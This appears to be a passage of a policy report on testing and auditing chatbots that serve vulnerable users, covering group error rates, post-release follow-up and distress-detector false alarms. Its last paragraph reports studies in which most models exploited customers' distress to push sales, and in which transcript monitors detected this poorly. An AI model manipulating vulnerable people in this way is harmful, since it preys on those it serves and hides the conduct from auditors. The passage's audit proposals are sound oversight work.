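For each group, the developer should publish the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected, with margins of error. If only the first share were published, an update that made older people reject everything would look like an improvement. In a group of 40 people, a 40% rate has a margin of about 15 points either way, so a finding of "no significant difference" gives little reassurance. The developer should also decide before the test how large an increase in either rate, in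 any group, would delay the release. OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that it is hard to hold back a release after seeing good average ratings.

After release, developers should ask users how the chatbot's answers affected them. With a user's permission, the chatbot could ask a week after answering a question about medicine or money whether the person followed the answer and how things turned out. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell the AI. Some of those harmed won't answer a follow-up either, so relatives, doctors and banks also need a simple way to report incidents. Staff can then rephrase the original question to test how often the chatbot repeats the mistake, and look for other users who received the same wrong answer.

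A chatbot can also support users of any age by responding to signs of need instead of guessing how old they are. If a user asks the same question three times or says the instructions are confusing, the chatbot can give one step at a time and offer to explain. If the question is about a medicine, it can link to the official leaflet.

Responses to signs of serious distress need more care, because severe cases are so rare that most alarms may be false. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it would find about 30 of the 33 severe cases and raise nearly 500 false alarms. That error rate is too high to justify automatically calling the user's family, though a gentle question or a helpline number would be reasonable.

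Developers must also check that a model uses these signs to help users, not exploit them. Most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested used customers' distress to make sales when a business gave the models a reason to. Outside auditors would struggle to detect this from transcripts alone, because the best detectors identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy and did worse on vulnerabilities they hadn't seen in training. Auditors therefore also need access to the hidden instructions. Tests with volunteers who have given their age could show whether the safeguards miss one age group more often than another, without the chatbot having to guess anyone else's age.
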